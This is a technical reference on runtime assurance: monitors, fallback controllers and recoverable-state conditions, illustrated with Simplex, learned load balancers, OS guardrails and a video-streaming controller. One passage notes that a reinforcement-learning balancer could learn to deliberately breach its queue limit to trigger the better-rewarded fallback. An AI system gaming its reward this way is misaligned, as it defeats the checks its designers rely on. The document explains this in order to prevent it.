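# The preconditions for runtime assurance

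## How a monitor and a fallback work, and the two conditions they need

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a system safe during operation when nobody can prove in advance that its controller will always act safely. Engineers use it on aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles and robots. It has three parts. The primary controller, which may be a neural network, another complicated program or a human pilot, makes the decisions in normal operation. It performs well but has not been proven safe. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers trust, or a fixed action such as braking to a stop. The monitor measures the state of the system and switches control to the fallback when that state comes too close to a limit.

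With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to prove that the primary controller is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the burden of proof moves to the mechanism that enforces safety. That proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. This may be the only way to assure the safety of a neural network, which is often too complex for engineers to rigorously guarantee how it will behave.

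This assumes that the monitor triggers in time and that the fallback can still help when it does. Roughly, no single decision must be able to cause a failure that the fallback cannot undo or repair, and the situation must worsen slowly enough for a warning to come before the loss. The exact form of both conditions depends on what the fallback can do and how long it takes to start.

### The Simplex architecture

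The design descends from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and co-workers developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s to address the problem of upgrading software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a better process and demonstrated it on a pilot line. The plant never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, the last attempt to modify that code had stopped production completely, and the line manager did not want to try again.

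The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority's answer. Sha and colleagues point out that this makes safe upgrades impossible. The vote cancels an upgrade made to only a minority of the copies, but if engineers upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system. They instead paired the new program with a different one, which need not give the same answers as long as its answers meet the same requirements. Similarly, an oxygen mask can stand in for a pressurised cabin because it also gives people enough oxygen. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the idea to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacture.

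The principle applies to more than upgrades. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's circle, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. A programmer has a slow sorting routine with a proof of correctness and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast routine runs in its own virtual machine, where it can rearrange the items but not add, alter or delete any. A single pass through its output shows whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast routine runs out of time, the slow routine sorts the items instead. The combination therefore always sorts correctly, however the fast routine orders the items.

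Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should fly under the normal controller only while the secondary controller could still stabilise it.

A monitor can check a sorted list after the sort has finished, because a badly sorted list harms nobody until somebody uses it and the original items are still there to sort again. If a flight command is checked only after it is carried out, a bad one has already moved the aircraft.

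### Acceptable states and recoverable states

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit the wall, so it breaks no safety rule at that moment, but it can no longer brake in time. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2024) makes the same point with a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A monitor that checked only for broken rules would trigger only after the fallback had become useless.

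So two sets of states need separate names. The constraint set $C$ contains every state that is acceptable now. A recoverable state is one from which the fallback, started now, keeps the system inside the constraint set for ever:

$$R = \{x : \phi_b(t;x) \in C \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

$x$ is the current state, and $\phi_b(t;x)$ is the state the system reaches if the fallback takes over at $x$ and runs for time $t$. Hobbs and colleagues call $R$ the safe set, as does *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021). If the fallback takes over while the system is in $R$, the system stays in $R$.

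For a simple enough system, the set of recoverable states has a formula. Hobbs and colleagues consider a spacecraft moving in a straight line towards an object, with thrusters that can change its speed by at most one unit per unit of time. Full reverse thrust stops it from speed $v$ within a distance of $v^2/2$, so at distance $s$ the state is recoverable only if $v^2 \le 2s$. At eight units from the object, the highest recoverable speed is 4. A spacecraft approaching at speed 5 from that distance needs 12.5 units to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable.

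The set $R$ depends on both the system and the fallback. Weaker thrusters would make $R$ smaller, and so would a less effective fallback with the same thrusters. A very cautious fallback can make $R$ so small that the system is safe but useless. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids collisions by never moving.

The definition also covers all future time, which no computer can simulate. Hobbs and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to find states where the system can clearly remain indefinitely, such as a vehicle at rest, an aeroplane circling in clear air, or a spacecraft on a harmless orbit. A state then counts as recoverable if the fallback's simulated path stays acceptable throughout and ends in one of those states. Dunlap and colleagues note that when a computer does this in flight, checking more points along the path extends the guarantee further into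 the future but takes longer.

### Deriving the two conditions

Sha and colleagues described a forerunner of the single-decision condition in 1995. They sorted the states of a plant into operational, hazardous and mishap states. Where the states are discrete, they measured the safety margin as the smallest number of hazardous states the system must pass through between normal operation and a mishap. If that number is zero, one step can lead from normal operation to a mishap. Their everyday example of a margin is a child-proof medicine bottle, which has a "push down" position between closed and open.

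The derivation below builds on the definitions above and adds the time a handover takes. The formalisation is original to this reference.

Suppose the primary controller makes discrete decisions and the monitor is reactive, meaning that it checks the effects of each decision after the system has carried it out. Let $Q$ be the set of states in which the monitor leaves the primary controller in charge. The monitor triggers as soon as the system leaves $Q$, and the fallback takes control $d$ decisions later.

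Now count the decisions that the primary controller makes after the last reading that raised no alarm. One decision takes the system out of $Q$ and causes the trigger. Then come $d$ more before the fallback has control. The detection delay, from the start of the problem to the takeover, is thus $d+1$ decisions, and the requirement follows:

*Starting from any state in $Q$, no run of $d+1$ primary decisions may leave $R$.*

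If this holds and the system starts in $Q$, the fallback always takes over in a recoverable state, and from there it never breaks the constraint. If some run of that length ends outside $R$, an unproven controller may produce it, and the fallback may then start too late. With $d = 0$, the handover is immediate and the requirement reduces to the single-decision condition that no one decision of the primary controller can take the system out of the recoverable states while the monitor leaves that controller in charge. A reactive monitor needs at least this much, because $d$ cannot be negative. In the terms of Sha and colleagues, at least $d+1$ hazardous states must separate normal operation from any mishap, and the fallback must be able to recover from each of them.

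The run must start in $Q$, not just anywhere in $R$. If no decision could take the system out of $R$ from any point in $R$, the primary controller could never cause a failure and the monitor would be unnecessary. Runtime assurance needs a border zone of states that are still recoverable but in which the primary controller has already lost control or is about to. Control should return to the primary controller only when the system is back in $Q$. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the alarm clears, from latched ones, which wait for a further condition such as a human operator's approval.

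For most systems nobody can check every possible run of decisions, but a bound on the damage per decision makes that unnecessary. Let $m(x)$ be a safety margin, a number such that $x$ is recoverable whenever $m(x) \ge 0$. Suppose that no primary decision lowers the margin by more than $L$. This is the gradual-degradation condition. A run of $d+1$ decisions then costs at most $(d+1)L$, so it suffices to trigger when the margin falls below

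$$\theta = (d+1)L$$

For example, a server might have a queue of waiting jobs, where the margin is the room left in the queue. Each decision adds at most $L = 50$ jobs, and the fallback takes control $d = 4$ decisions after the trigger. The monitor should therefore trigger when the remaining room falls below 250 jobs. In the worst case, it reads exactly 250 and does not trigger. The next decision reduces the room to 200 and causes the trigger. The next four decisions use up that room, so the queue is full but has not overflowed when the fallback takes over.

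The threshold must account for the decision that causes the trigger, so $4 \times 50 = 200$ is too low. With that threshold, a reading of 200 raises no alarm, the next decision reduces the room to 150, and four more overflow the queue by 50 jobs.

The example also assumes that the queue never grows once the fallback is in control. If the fallback may let in another 30 jobs before the queue starts to shrink, a queue with room for 10 is acceptable but not recoverable, and the threshold rises to 280. A designer must measure the margin to the edge of $R$, which the queue reaches before the edge of $C$.

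In physical systems $L$ is often small, because actuators have limits and controllers decide many times a second. For the spacecraft, $2s - v^2$ can serve as the margin. At speeds up to 4, one decision that lasts 0.1 units of time lowers the margin by at most 1.62, even with full thrust in the wrong direction. If the handover takes 0.4 units of time, then $d = 4$ and the threshold is 8.1. A controller that decides ten times as often lowers the margin about a tenth as much per decision, but the same handover now spans 40 decisions, so the threshold only falls to about 6.6. Faster decisions reduce the loss from the one decision that causes the trigger, but they don't shorten the handover. Some delay always remains in a machine. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that a robot's body and surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes.

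### When one decision can use up the whole margin

Suppose the queue can hold 1,000 jobs and a single decision can send it 1,200. If the monitor triggers when free space falls below a threshold of 1,000 or less, it does not trigger when the queue is empty, and the next decision can overflow the queue. A higher threshold triggers the monitor even when the queue is empty, so the primary controller never runs. A faster monitor does not help, because a reactive monitor cannot measure the jobs until they arrive.

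A slow handover can produce the same deadlock because jobs accumulate while it takes place. With 50 jobs per decision and a handover that takes 20 decisions, the formula gives a threshold of 1,050, which is again more than the queue can hold. The designer can fix this by ordinary means, such as a quicker handover or a longer queue. But a quicker handover doesn't help with the decision that sends 1,200 jobs. For that, the designer has to make the margin larger than any one decision can consume, make the decisions smaller (for example, by capping each batch at 50 jobs), or inspect them before they take effect.

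Even when a threshold works, raising it makes the fallback take over more often when nothing was about to go wrong. How much of this people will tolerate depends on the system, and Hobbs and colleagues use lift doors to show one end of the range. Doors that reopen for no reason are only a nuisance, since passengers can take the stairs, but it is dangerous if the doors fail to detect a person.

### A signal the monitor can measure and a fallback that works

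The threshold formula uses the true margin, but the monitor has only a measurement of it. Sha and colleagues assumed that the states of the plant were observable and controllable. Hsu and colleagues also assume perfect observation for much of their review, though they call it "always a simplification". An error with a known bound is easy to handle by adding the bound to the threshold. If the monitor can overstate the room in the queue by at most 20 jobs, the threshold goes from 250 to 270. If an attacker writes the monitor's readings, the error has no such bound, so no threshold can compensate for it.

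Some problems do not appear in any measurement until late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, describes how an early mistake in a long task can pass from one subtask to the next and become apparent only when recovery is difficult or impossible. In that case, the system left $R$ before any measured quantity changed. The detection delay can therefore be far too long even if the handover is instant.

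The fallback must also work when the monitor switches to it. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the unproven software cannot corrupt the fallback, that the fallback runs on time, and that it functions correctly under every fault the designers have assumed. These requirements mostly concern software. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha add in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how the system responds to commands, so a fallback designed for the intact system may fail on the damaged one. Such damage also changes the set $R$, so a monitor that still uses the old $R$ will trigger in the wrong place.

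Designers often use stopping as the fallback, and it works well for a parked vehicle or an idle server. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something. If stopping from a given state breaks the constraint, that state is not recoverable under a stopping fallback, even if the situation looks calm.

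### Checking a decision before the system carries it out

A pre-execution check, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as a probe step, predicts the effect of a proposed decision and can block it. The monitor uses a model of the system to compute the next state $F(x,u)$ from the current state $x$ and the proposed decision $u$. If the next state is in $R$, the set of recoverable states, the decision goes ahead. If not, the fallback acts instead. A system that starts in $R$ then stays in $R$, because every decision that passes the check and every action of the fallback leads to a state in $R$.

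This argument does not need the single-decision condition, because a harmful decision never reaches the system, however much harm it could do. For the queue of 1,000 places, the check is a subtraction. The batch of 1,200 jobs does not fit, so it stays where it is.

The name Simplex can mislead because it covers both kinds of monitor. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe has a buffer around the danger zone, and its monitor is reactive. The monitor in Sha's 2008 account checks commands before execution, rejecting any that might take the system out of its stability margin and allowing all others. A monitor that uses prediction can still be reactive. Some monitors, including the one that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, simulate the fallback's path from the present state and trigger when that path comes too close to the limit. Such a monitor computes the edge of $R$ during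 operation, but the single-decision condition still applies because it checks the system's current state.

The monitor has to check whether the system can recover from the next state. If it checked only whether that state was acceptable, the car could drive on until it was two feet from the wall, too close to stop. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about inertia and then describes a check that needs no proven fallback. The monitor always stores a plan, a sequence of commands that it has already found to keep the system safe indefinitely. At each step the primary controller proposes one command, and a second controller, also unproven, extends it into a complete new plan. The monitor simulates the new plan and adopts it only if it keeps the system safe indefinitely. Otherwise, or if the computation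 takes too long, the system continues with the stored plan. Because the monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, it follows by induction that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that it started with a safe plan.

A monitor could satisfy that theorem by rejecting everything. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the primary controller keeps control throughout if it proposes only recoverable commands, the second controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew them without the check, but with it in place, 15 aircraft crossed and kept 1,500 feet apart.

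The check needs an accurate prediction. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system differs significantly from the model, and that predictions of the fallback's path may become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they extend. As with measurement, a known error requires extra margin. If the prediction can overstate the margin by at most $e$, the check must require a predicted margin of at least $e$. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider an accurate model a heavy assumption, since conventional control theory also assumes one. That seems reasonable for aircraft and spacecraft, whose equations of motion engineers know well. It is much less convincing where the next state depends on what other people do, because then nobody can say how large $e$ is.

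### Deciding whether to use runtime assurance

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller could meet the requirements or if exhaustive verification of the primary controller is feasible. They also warn that it may be a needless complication if the system is not critical to safety or to its mission. Runtime assurance adds components that can fail, requires more evidence for certification, and gives attackers more openings. The remaining candidates are critical systems that need a complex controller which conventional testing and analysis cannot certify.

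Neither question tests for the single-decision condition. This omission matters little in a tutorial about vehicles and spacecraft, because the switching algorithms that Hobbs and colleagues spell out check commands in advance, and a thruster has only a limited effect in a tenth of a second. It could mislead designers of other systems. Suppose the queue that one decision can overflow belonged to a critical service that only an uncertifiable controller could run. The queue would pass both questions, but a designer who then installed a reactive monitor would lose the jobs at the first bad decision.

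## A learned load balancer that hands over when queues grow

A load balancer shares incoming requests among several servers. Each decision adds one request to one queue, so no single decision can overflow a long queue, and mistakes show up as queues that grow over time. In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) built a reactive monitor around a neural network load balancer.

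The network learns by reinforcement learning: it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Engineers often train such networks in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm. Mao and colleagues wanted theirs to keep learning in the live system, because no simulator covers every change in traffic and a network trained on a mixture of workloads performs worse than one tuned to the current workload. But a network that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and in a live system these can create a backlog that it never clears, which also prevents it from learning anything useful. Mao and colleagues call their remedy "training wheels", after the extra wheels that limit how far a child's bicycle can lean.

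### How the handover works

A front end, such as a web search engine, sends requests to servers that hold copies of the same data. For each request, the network chooses a server and a timeout. If no answer arrives before the timeout, the load balancer sends a duplicate, called a hedged request, to another server. Hedging helps when a request is stuck behind a slow job, but every duplicate adds work, so a short timeout that works well under light load can overwhelm a busy system.

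The network's inputs are the length of every queue and a list of the servers that already have the request. Its reward at decision $i$ is

$$r_i = -(t_i - t_{i-1})\,M_i$$

where $t_i$ is the time of the decision and $M_i$ is the number of unfinished requests, duplicates included. Added up over many decisions, this is minus the total time that requests spend in the system, so the network earns most by finishing them quickly.

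The monitor triggers when the longest queue reaches 100 requests. Ideally, it would check whether requests arrive faster in the long run than the servers can process them, but that is difficult to measure directly. The fallback sends each new request to the server with the shortest queue, without duplicating it, and keeps control until every queue is empty.

The network also learns from the handovers. While the fallback runs, the training objective includes an extra penalty. Without it, an untrained network would learn to break the limit to trigger the fallback, which earns better rewards than the network's own random choices, and the network would never improve beyond the fallback's performance. If the fallback triggers repeatedly after being idle for 500,000 decisions, the workload has probably changed, so each violation then makes the network's choices more random. This randomness slowly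 fades as the network settles on a new policy.

Mao and colleagues prove that the limit does not reduce long-run performance if the best possible policy never enters the forbidden states, because that policy is then also the best one under the limit. The theorem covers what the network can eventually learn, not whether the monitor triggers early enough, which depends on how fast the queues grow.

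### Why one bad placement costs little

Suppose ten servers each process 100 requests a second, and 800 requests arrive each second. If the network sends one request to a server where 50 others are waiting, that request waits half a second longer than it would have at an idle server. Each request that joins the queue behind it waits an extra hundredth of a second. The mistake has no further effect once the server has processed the misdirected request.

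A bad policy overloads the servers by repeating a mistake faster than they can absorb it. If the network duplicates half of all requests, the servers receive 1,200 a second and fall behind by 200. If the excess is spread evenly, each queue grows by 20 requests a second, and the monitor triggers after 5 seconds, when the network has made 6,000 placements. The fallback makes no duplicates, so the load returns to 800 a second and the servers clear the backlog of 1,000 requests in another 5 seconds. A policy that sent everything to one server would trigger the monitor after about 0.14 seconds, but still only after more than 100 decisions.

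The loss per decision in the margin formula is therefore tiny compared with the room in the queue, but only if the margin is measured in requests. In the simulation that Mao and colleagues used, request sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which has no maximum, so a single request can occupy a server for an arbitrarily long time. The queue length shows this only after other requests have piled up behind it. The method still works because the other nine servers keep running and the slow one eventually finishes, so lateness is not total failure. If one late answer did irreparable harm, the single-decision condition would fail even though every queue still grew by one request at a time.

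The fallback also needs spare capacity. If 1,100 requests arrive each second, the queues grow under any placement rule, and no state is recoverable.

### What happened when the workload changed

Mao and colleagues simulated ten servers of unequal speed and changed the workload three times without warning while the network kept learning. They first increased the share of small requests, then doubled the arrival rate, and finally shuffled the servers' speeds. Each time, the network's existing policy soon pushed a queue past 100 and the fallback took over. No queue reached 300, response times stayed below 100 milliseconds, and the network gradually adapted.

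Without the monitor and the fallback, performance collapsed within the first 1% of the experiment. The network duplicated too many requests and placed them badly, and the queues grew without limit. With both in place, the network still regularly broke the 100-request limit early in training, but response times rarely exceeded 100 milliseconds.

On two of the workloads, the protected network's average and 90th-percentile response times were also 9.8% and 11.5% lower than those of the best fixed rule. The fallback performed poorly at the 90th percentile because it never hedges, but this is acceptable because it only has to empty the queues.

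These are preliminary results from one simulation. Queues grew past the trigger level of 100, and nobody proved that they would stay below 300.

### Which systems the method excludes

Mao and colleagues recommend the method for applications that behave like queues. They say that a fallback that keeps the servers busy can restore safety as long as "the effect of an action is diminished (and eventually erased) over time". They do not name gradual degradation as a requirement or discuss systems in which one decision can be catastrophic.

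That condition rules out irreversible decisions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, because their effects never fade. It still allows sudden harm. If one decision could send 1,200 jobs to a single server, the effect would eventually fade as the server worked through them, but every job queued behind them would be late. The load balancer avoids this because each decision moves only one request, though this reason is only implicit in the paper.

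Mao and colleagues exclude only one application by name, the self-driving vehicle, because they say it has "no guaranteed-safe fallback policy". They do not mention how quickly a car can crash. They also ask for frequent decisions and for rewards that quickly reflect each decision, but these requirements serve learning, since a network needs many examples before it can adapt to a new workload.

They require the fallback to bring the system back from any state it inherits, however bad. If it can, every state is recoverable in a loose sense, and the single-decision condition holds automatically. But they only require the fallback to succeed eventually, whereas strict recoverability requires the system to stay acceptable throughout. If the constraint set includes a firm limit of 100 milliseconds, a queue that drains after ten seconds does not meet it.

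### Safeguards in later systems

Two of the same researchers tested a similar safeguard in a simulation, using traffic recorded from a large web company's servers. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022), a proxy sends every request to the shortest of ten queues, and the network only sets the hedging timeout, to between 3 and 300 milliseconds, or switches hedging off. The safeguard switches hedging off when any queue passes 50 requests and returns control to the network once every queue is below 3. The wide gap between those thresholds keeps control from switching back and forth while the queues are still long.

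Without the safeguard, the 95th-percentile latency (the time within which 95% of requests finish) during training could be about ten times as high as its worst value with the safeguard. In some unprotected runs, the network never learned a workable policy, and the queues grew beyond tens of thousands of requests.

Each decision in this system affects more requests than in the first one, because one timeout applies to all the requests that arrive in half a second. At 800 requests a second, one decision covers 400 requests and can create up to 400 duplicates, or 40 per server. A trigger at 50 still works if the servers can hold considerably more than that, but it would leave little room in a queue with 100 places.

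The safeguard limits the damage while the network learns, but it doesn't stop the network from forgetting what it learned before. When an earlier workload returned, a network that had since been trained on a different one had to learn it again. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore trained a separate network for each kind of workload.

A queue monitor detects a problem only when requests are already waiting. Earlier signals can shorten the detection delay, and *SOL* (Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues, 2022) requires several of them. SOL is a framework for small learning programs that manage individual servers in a cloud such as Microsoft's Azure. Each program has a model that makes predictions and an actuator that acts on them. SOL runs the two in separate loops so that a stalled model cannot prevent the actuator from taking a safe action. The program discards implausible readings before the model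 learns from them, and it ignores the model's predictions while they are inaccurate. Predictions expire, and when no usable one is available, the actuator takes a conservative default action. The actuator also checks the end result directly, whatever the model's condition.

One such program learns when to run processors above their normal speed, which accelerates some work and wastes power on the rest. It checks its model over the last 10 seconds and the end result over the last 100. Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues say the second check is often a lagging indicator. In one failure test, the program's power consumption rose by 18% with the safeguards and by 268% without them. Another program lends idle processor cores to other customers' work and predicts every 25 milliseconds how many their owners will need. Both programs have easy fallbacks because their decisions can be reversed, by returning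 a processor to normal speed or a borrowed core to its owner.

In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (2025), Saxena, Chen and colleagues object that SOL ties each check to one program, although several learned programs may together cause a problem such as unfair scheduling. They propose guardrails for the kernel, the core of an operating system. A developer writes a property that should hold and an action to take if it doesn't, and software compiles them into a monitor inside the kernel. The property can concern a model's inputs, its outputs or the behaviour of the whole system. The action may be to log the violation, replace the model with an older rule, retrain it, or stop a low-priority task to free resources.

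The demonstration uses LinnOS, a model that predicts which disk accesses will be slow so that the storage system can send them to another copy of the data. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often the model has wrongly sent a request to a slow disk. If the rate exceeds 5%, the guardrail disables the model. In the demonstration, average latency fell after the guardrail disabled the model.

A busy disk could serve 10,000 requests between two such checks. That does little harm if each mistake adds only a fraction of a millisecond of delay, but the same timer would be useless for protecting a property that one decision can destroy. Saxena and colleagues also warn that guardrails can interfere with one another, because correcting one violation may cause another and make the system oscillate between them. A proof that one fallback works on its own does not show that it still works when a second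 monitor undoes its effect.

### When a slow rise hides a tipping point

A steadily lengthening queue may not give much warning, because the system can lose the ability to recover long before the queue is full. In a metastable failure, a temporary overload pushes a system into a state that keeps it overloaded after the original cause has gone. Retries are a common cause.

Suppose a server can process 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. If a client gets no answer within one second, it resends the request once. The server cannot detect that the first copy is now useless, so it processes both. As long as fewer than 1,000 requests are waiting, every client gets an answer within a second, and the spare capacity shortens the queue by 200 requests a second.

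Now traffic rises to 1,300 requests a second. After three seconds, 900 requests are waiting. If the surge ends then, the queue empties in 4.5 seconds. If it lasts one second longer, 1,200 requests are waiting and every new one waits more than a second. Clients send these requests again, so the server soon receives 1,600 requests a second, of which only 800 are new. The queue then grows by 600 a second even though new traffic is back to normal, and the server spends all its time on requests that clients have abandoned.

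In general, let new requests arrive at rate $\lambda$, let the server process them at rate $\mu$, and let clients send $k$ copies of a request that keeps timing out. The overload can sustain itself when

$$\lambda < \mu < k\lambda$$

The left-hand inequality means that the server can handle its normal load, and the right-hand one means that it can't handle the load once every client retries. The tipping point is a queue of $\mu T$ requests, where $T$ is the clients' timeout. With $\lambda = 400$, the server in the example would recover by itself, because it can process even the doubled load. Two servers with empty queues may therefore look equally healthy even though only one of them would recover from a long queue by itself.

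During the surge, the queue grows by 300 requests a second both before and after the tipping point, so a monitor can't detect that point from the growth rate. If the server has memory for 10,000 requests, a monitor that triggers at 5,000 leaves half of it free. But unless the fallback can stop the retries, the queue passed the last recoverable state 4,000 requests earlier. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control in radio networks, describes a monitor that triggers outside the recoverable states as "late by construction", and calls confusing acceptable states with recoverable ones a common error.

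If the handover takes half a second, the surge adds another 150 requests, so the monitor must trigger at 850 requests or fewer to stay short of the tipping point. If the server slows to 900 requests a second, the tipping point falls to 900 and the same surge adds 200 requests during the handover. The monitor must then trigger at 700, so a threshold fixed at 850 would be too high.

If the fallback could break the cycle, the trigger could come later. Sending requests to the shortest queue does not break it, as failed training runs by Hamadanian and colleagues illustrate, although the researchers do not use the term "metastable". In those runs the proxy was already choosing the shortest queue each time, but once the queues were long enough, every request took more than 300 milliseconds, the longest timeout available, and the proxy duplicated all of them. Only switching hedging off completely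 could have drained the queues, and they grew into unfamiliar states faster than the network could learn to do this.

In that system, the controller created the duplicates, so a handover ended them. Retries come from clients, and a load balancer can stop them only if it has further powers, such as rejecting repeated requests or discarding those whose senders have given up. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires that the fallback can act more strongly than the controller it replaces, since otherwise it cannot undo what that controller did. The shortest-queue rule cannot act more strongly than the learned balancer. It doesn't need to while the queues drain by themselves, but it does past the tipping point, where they no longer drain without help.

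Robots show a similar gap between the loss of control and its visible result. *RESCUE* (2026) tested failed runs to find the last step at which an intervention could still have rescued them. In runs where the robot dropped an object, that step came a median of 34 steps before the drop, and the monitors' alarms often came too late. This deadline also depended on the fallback. In the 13 failures that allowed a comparison, a scripted recovery could start a median of 40 steps later than an intervention that let the robot's policy continue. But in 33 of 66 failures, the scripted recovery did not meet the criterion for a rescue at any tested point, so an earlier alarm at one of those points would not have been enough.

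### Handing over too early

Triggering the fallback earlier also has a drawback, because a controller that is adapting to new conditions may have to get worse before it gets better. When the workload changes, the network tries unfamiliar timeouts and placements, and some of them lengthen the queues. If the fallback takes over at the first sign of trouble, the network gets no data on how its attempt would have ended. Mao and colleagues point out that their training method can use only data from the network's own decisions, so frequent handovers make a substantial part of the data unusable. Their theorem does not solve this problem, because it covers only cases where the best policy stays within the limit and does not establish how long the network takes to find that policy.

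Hamadanian and colleagues met the problem in a second study, in which a network chose the picture quality of streamed video. If it chooses too high a quality, the player uses up its store of downloaded video and playback stops. They therefore let the network choose only when the store was large and used a simple rule otherwise. This prevented most of the interruptions, but the network never learned what to do when the store was nearly empty. To train it for that case, they gave the network false readings that showed a large store as smaller than it was. They could simulate the smaller store because simple arithmetic predicts how it fills and empties. They also gradually lowered the threshold for the handover to zero during training, so the finished network ran without a fallback.

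A deadline can give the controller more freedom than a threshold. The monitor lets the controller remain in a degraded state for a limited time and hands over only if it has not recovered by then. Work on conformal recovery deadlines took up this problem in 2026. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a sample of past cases into a limit with a known error rate, and its standard form can set such a deadline. Engineers record $n$ episodes in which the controller got worse and then recovered by itself, and sort them by how long recovery took. To interrupt at most a share $\alpha$ of future recoveries, they use the recovery time at position

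$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th shortest time. If that time is 12 seconds, a monitor that waits 12 seconds has at most a 5% chance of interrupting a controller that would have recovered.

The guarantee limits premature handovers, but it doesn't show that the system will still be recoverable after the wait. In the retry example, the surge takes an empty queue to its tipping point in about 3.3 seconds, so a wait of 12 seconds would be far too long. The monitor has to hand over at the deadline or when the system nears the edge of the recoverable states, whichever comes first. If the system nearly always nears that edge before the deadline, the controller cannot safely adapt in the live system, and the engineers must add capacity, strengthen the fallback or train the controller elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the next episode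 resembles the recorded ones, and a change in the workload can break that assumption just when the controller needs to adapt.

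## A video player that reverts to a simple rule when its network is unsure

The load balancer's monitor triggers on a long queue. A monitor can also trigger before anything has gone wrong, when conditions differ from the controller's training data. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tested this idea on a video player in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define the online safety assurance problem as deciding whether the controller's next decision is reliable, given its training data and everything it has observed in operation. If the decision is judged unreliable, a simpler rule takes over.

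### How a player chooses the picture quality

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of about four seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but a larger file. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer, and playback stalls when the buffer is empty. Before downloading each chunk, the player chooses its bitrate. Engineers call this adaptive bitrate selection.

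If the connection carries $C$ bits a second, a chunk that holds $V$ seconds of video at bitrate $R$ takes $VR/C$ seconds to download. The buffer loses that much video in the meantime and gains $V$ seconds when the chunk arrives, so unless playback stalls it changes by

$$\Delta B = V - \frac{VR}{C}$$

A bitrate above the connection's capacity shrinks the buffer. Many players cannot cancel a download once it has started, so they must keep the chosen bitrate until the chunk arrives.

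Network capacity is hard to predict. *A Buffer-Based Approach to Rate Adaptation* (Huang, Johari and colleagues, 2014) shows a Netflix session in which capacity ranged from 500 to 17,000 kilobits per second (kbps). In another session, capacity dropped from 5,000 to 350 kbps, but the player kept requesting video at 3,000 kbps. Playback froze for 200 seconds, although the connection could have carried the lowest-quality video, at 235 kbps, throughout.

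Their remedy sets the bitrate from the buffer level alone. The player requests the lowest bitrate while the buffer is within a reserve called the reservoir. Above that, the bitrate rises with the buffer across a range called the cushion, and beyond the cushion the player requests the highest. Let $f(B)$ be the bitrate at buffer level $B$, $r$ the reservoir and $R_{\min}$ the lowest bitrate. The rule is in what Huang and colleagues call the safe area if

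$$\frac{V f(B)}{R_{\min}} \le B - r$$

So even if capacity falls to the lowest bitrate, the chunk arrives before the buffer shrinks into the reservoir. In trials on Netflix, a version that also estimated capacity during the first minutes stalled 10–20% less often than the service's algorithm at the time, with a similar average bitrate.

*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) replaced the fixed rule with a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning. Researchers still use Pensieve as a test case, and *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) calls it widely studied. Pensieve's 25 inputs are the throughput and download time of each of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at six bitrates, the buffer level, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate. It outputs a probability for each of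 the six bitrates, which range from 300 to 4,300 kbps. It trains in a simulator that simulates 100 hours of downloads in 10 minutes. During training, a second neural network, called the critic, learns to predict the reward that will follow from each state.

In tests by Mao and colleagues, Pensieve's average quality score was 12–25% higher than that of the best existing method. They also reported that Pensieve worked well on connections unlike those in its training data.

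### What one bad choice can cost

Rotman and colleagues scored the playback of $N$ chunks with a standard formula for quality of experience:

$$\text{QoE} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(R_n - \mu T_n\right) - \sum_{n=2}^{N} \left|R_n - R_{n-1}\right|$$

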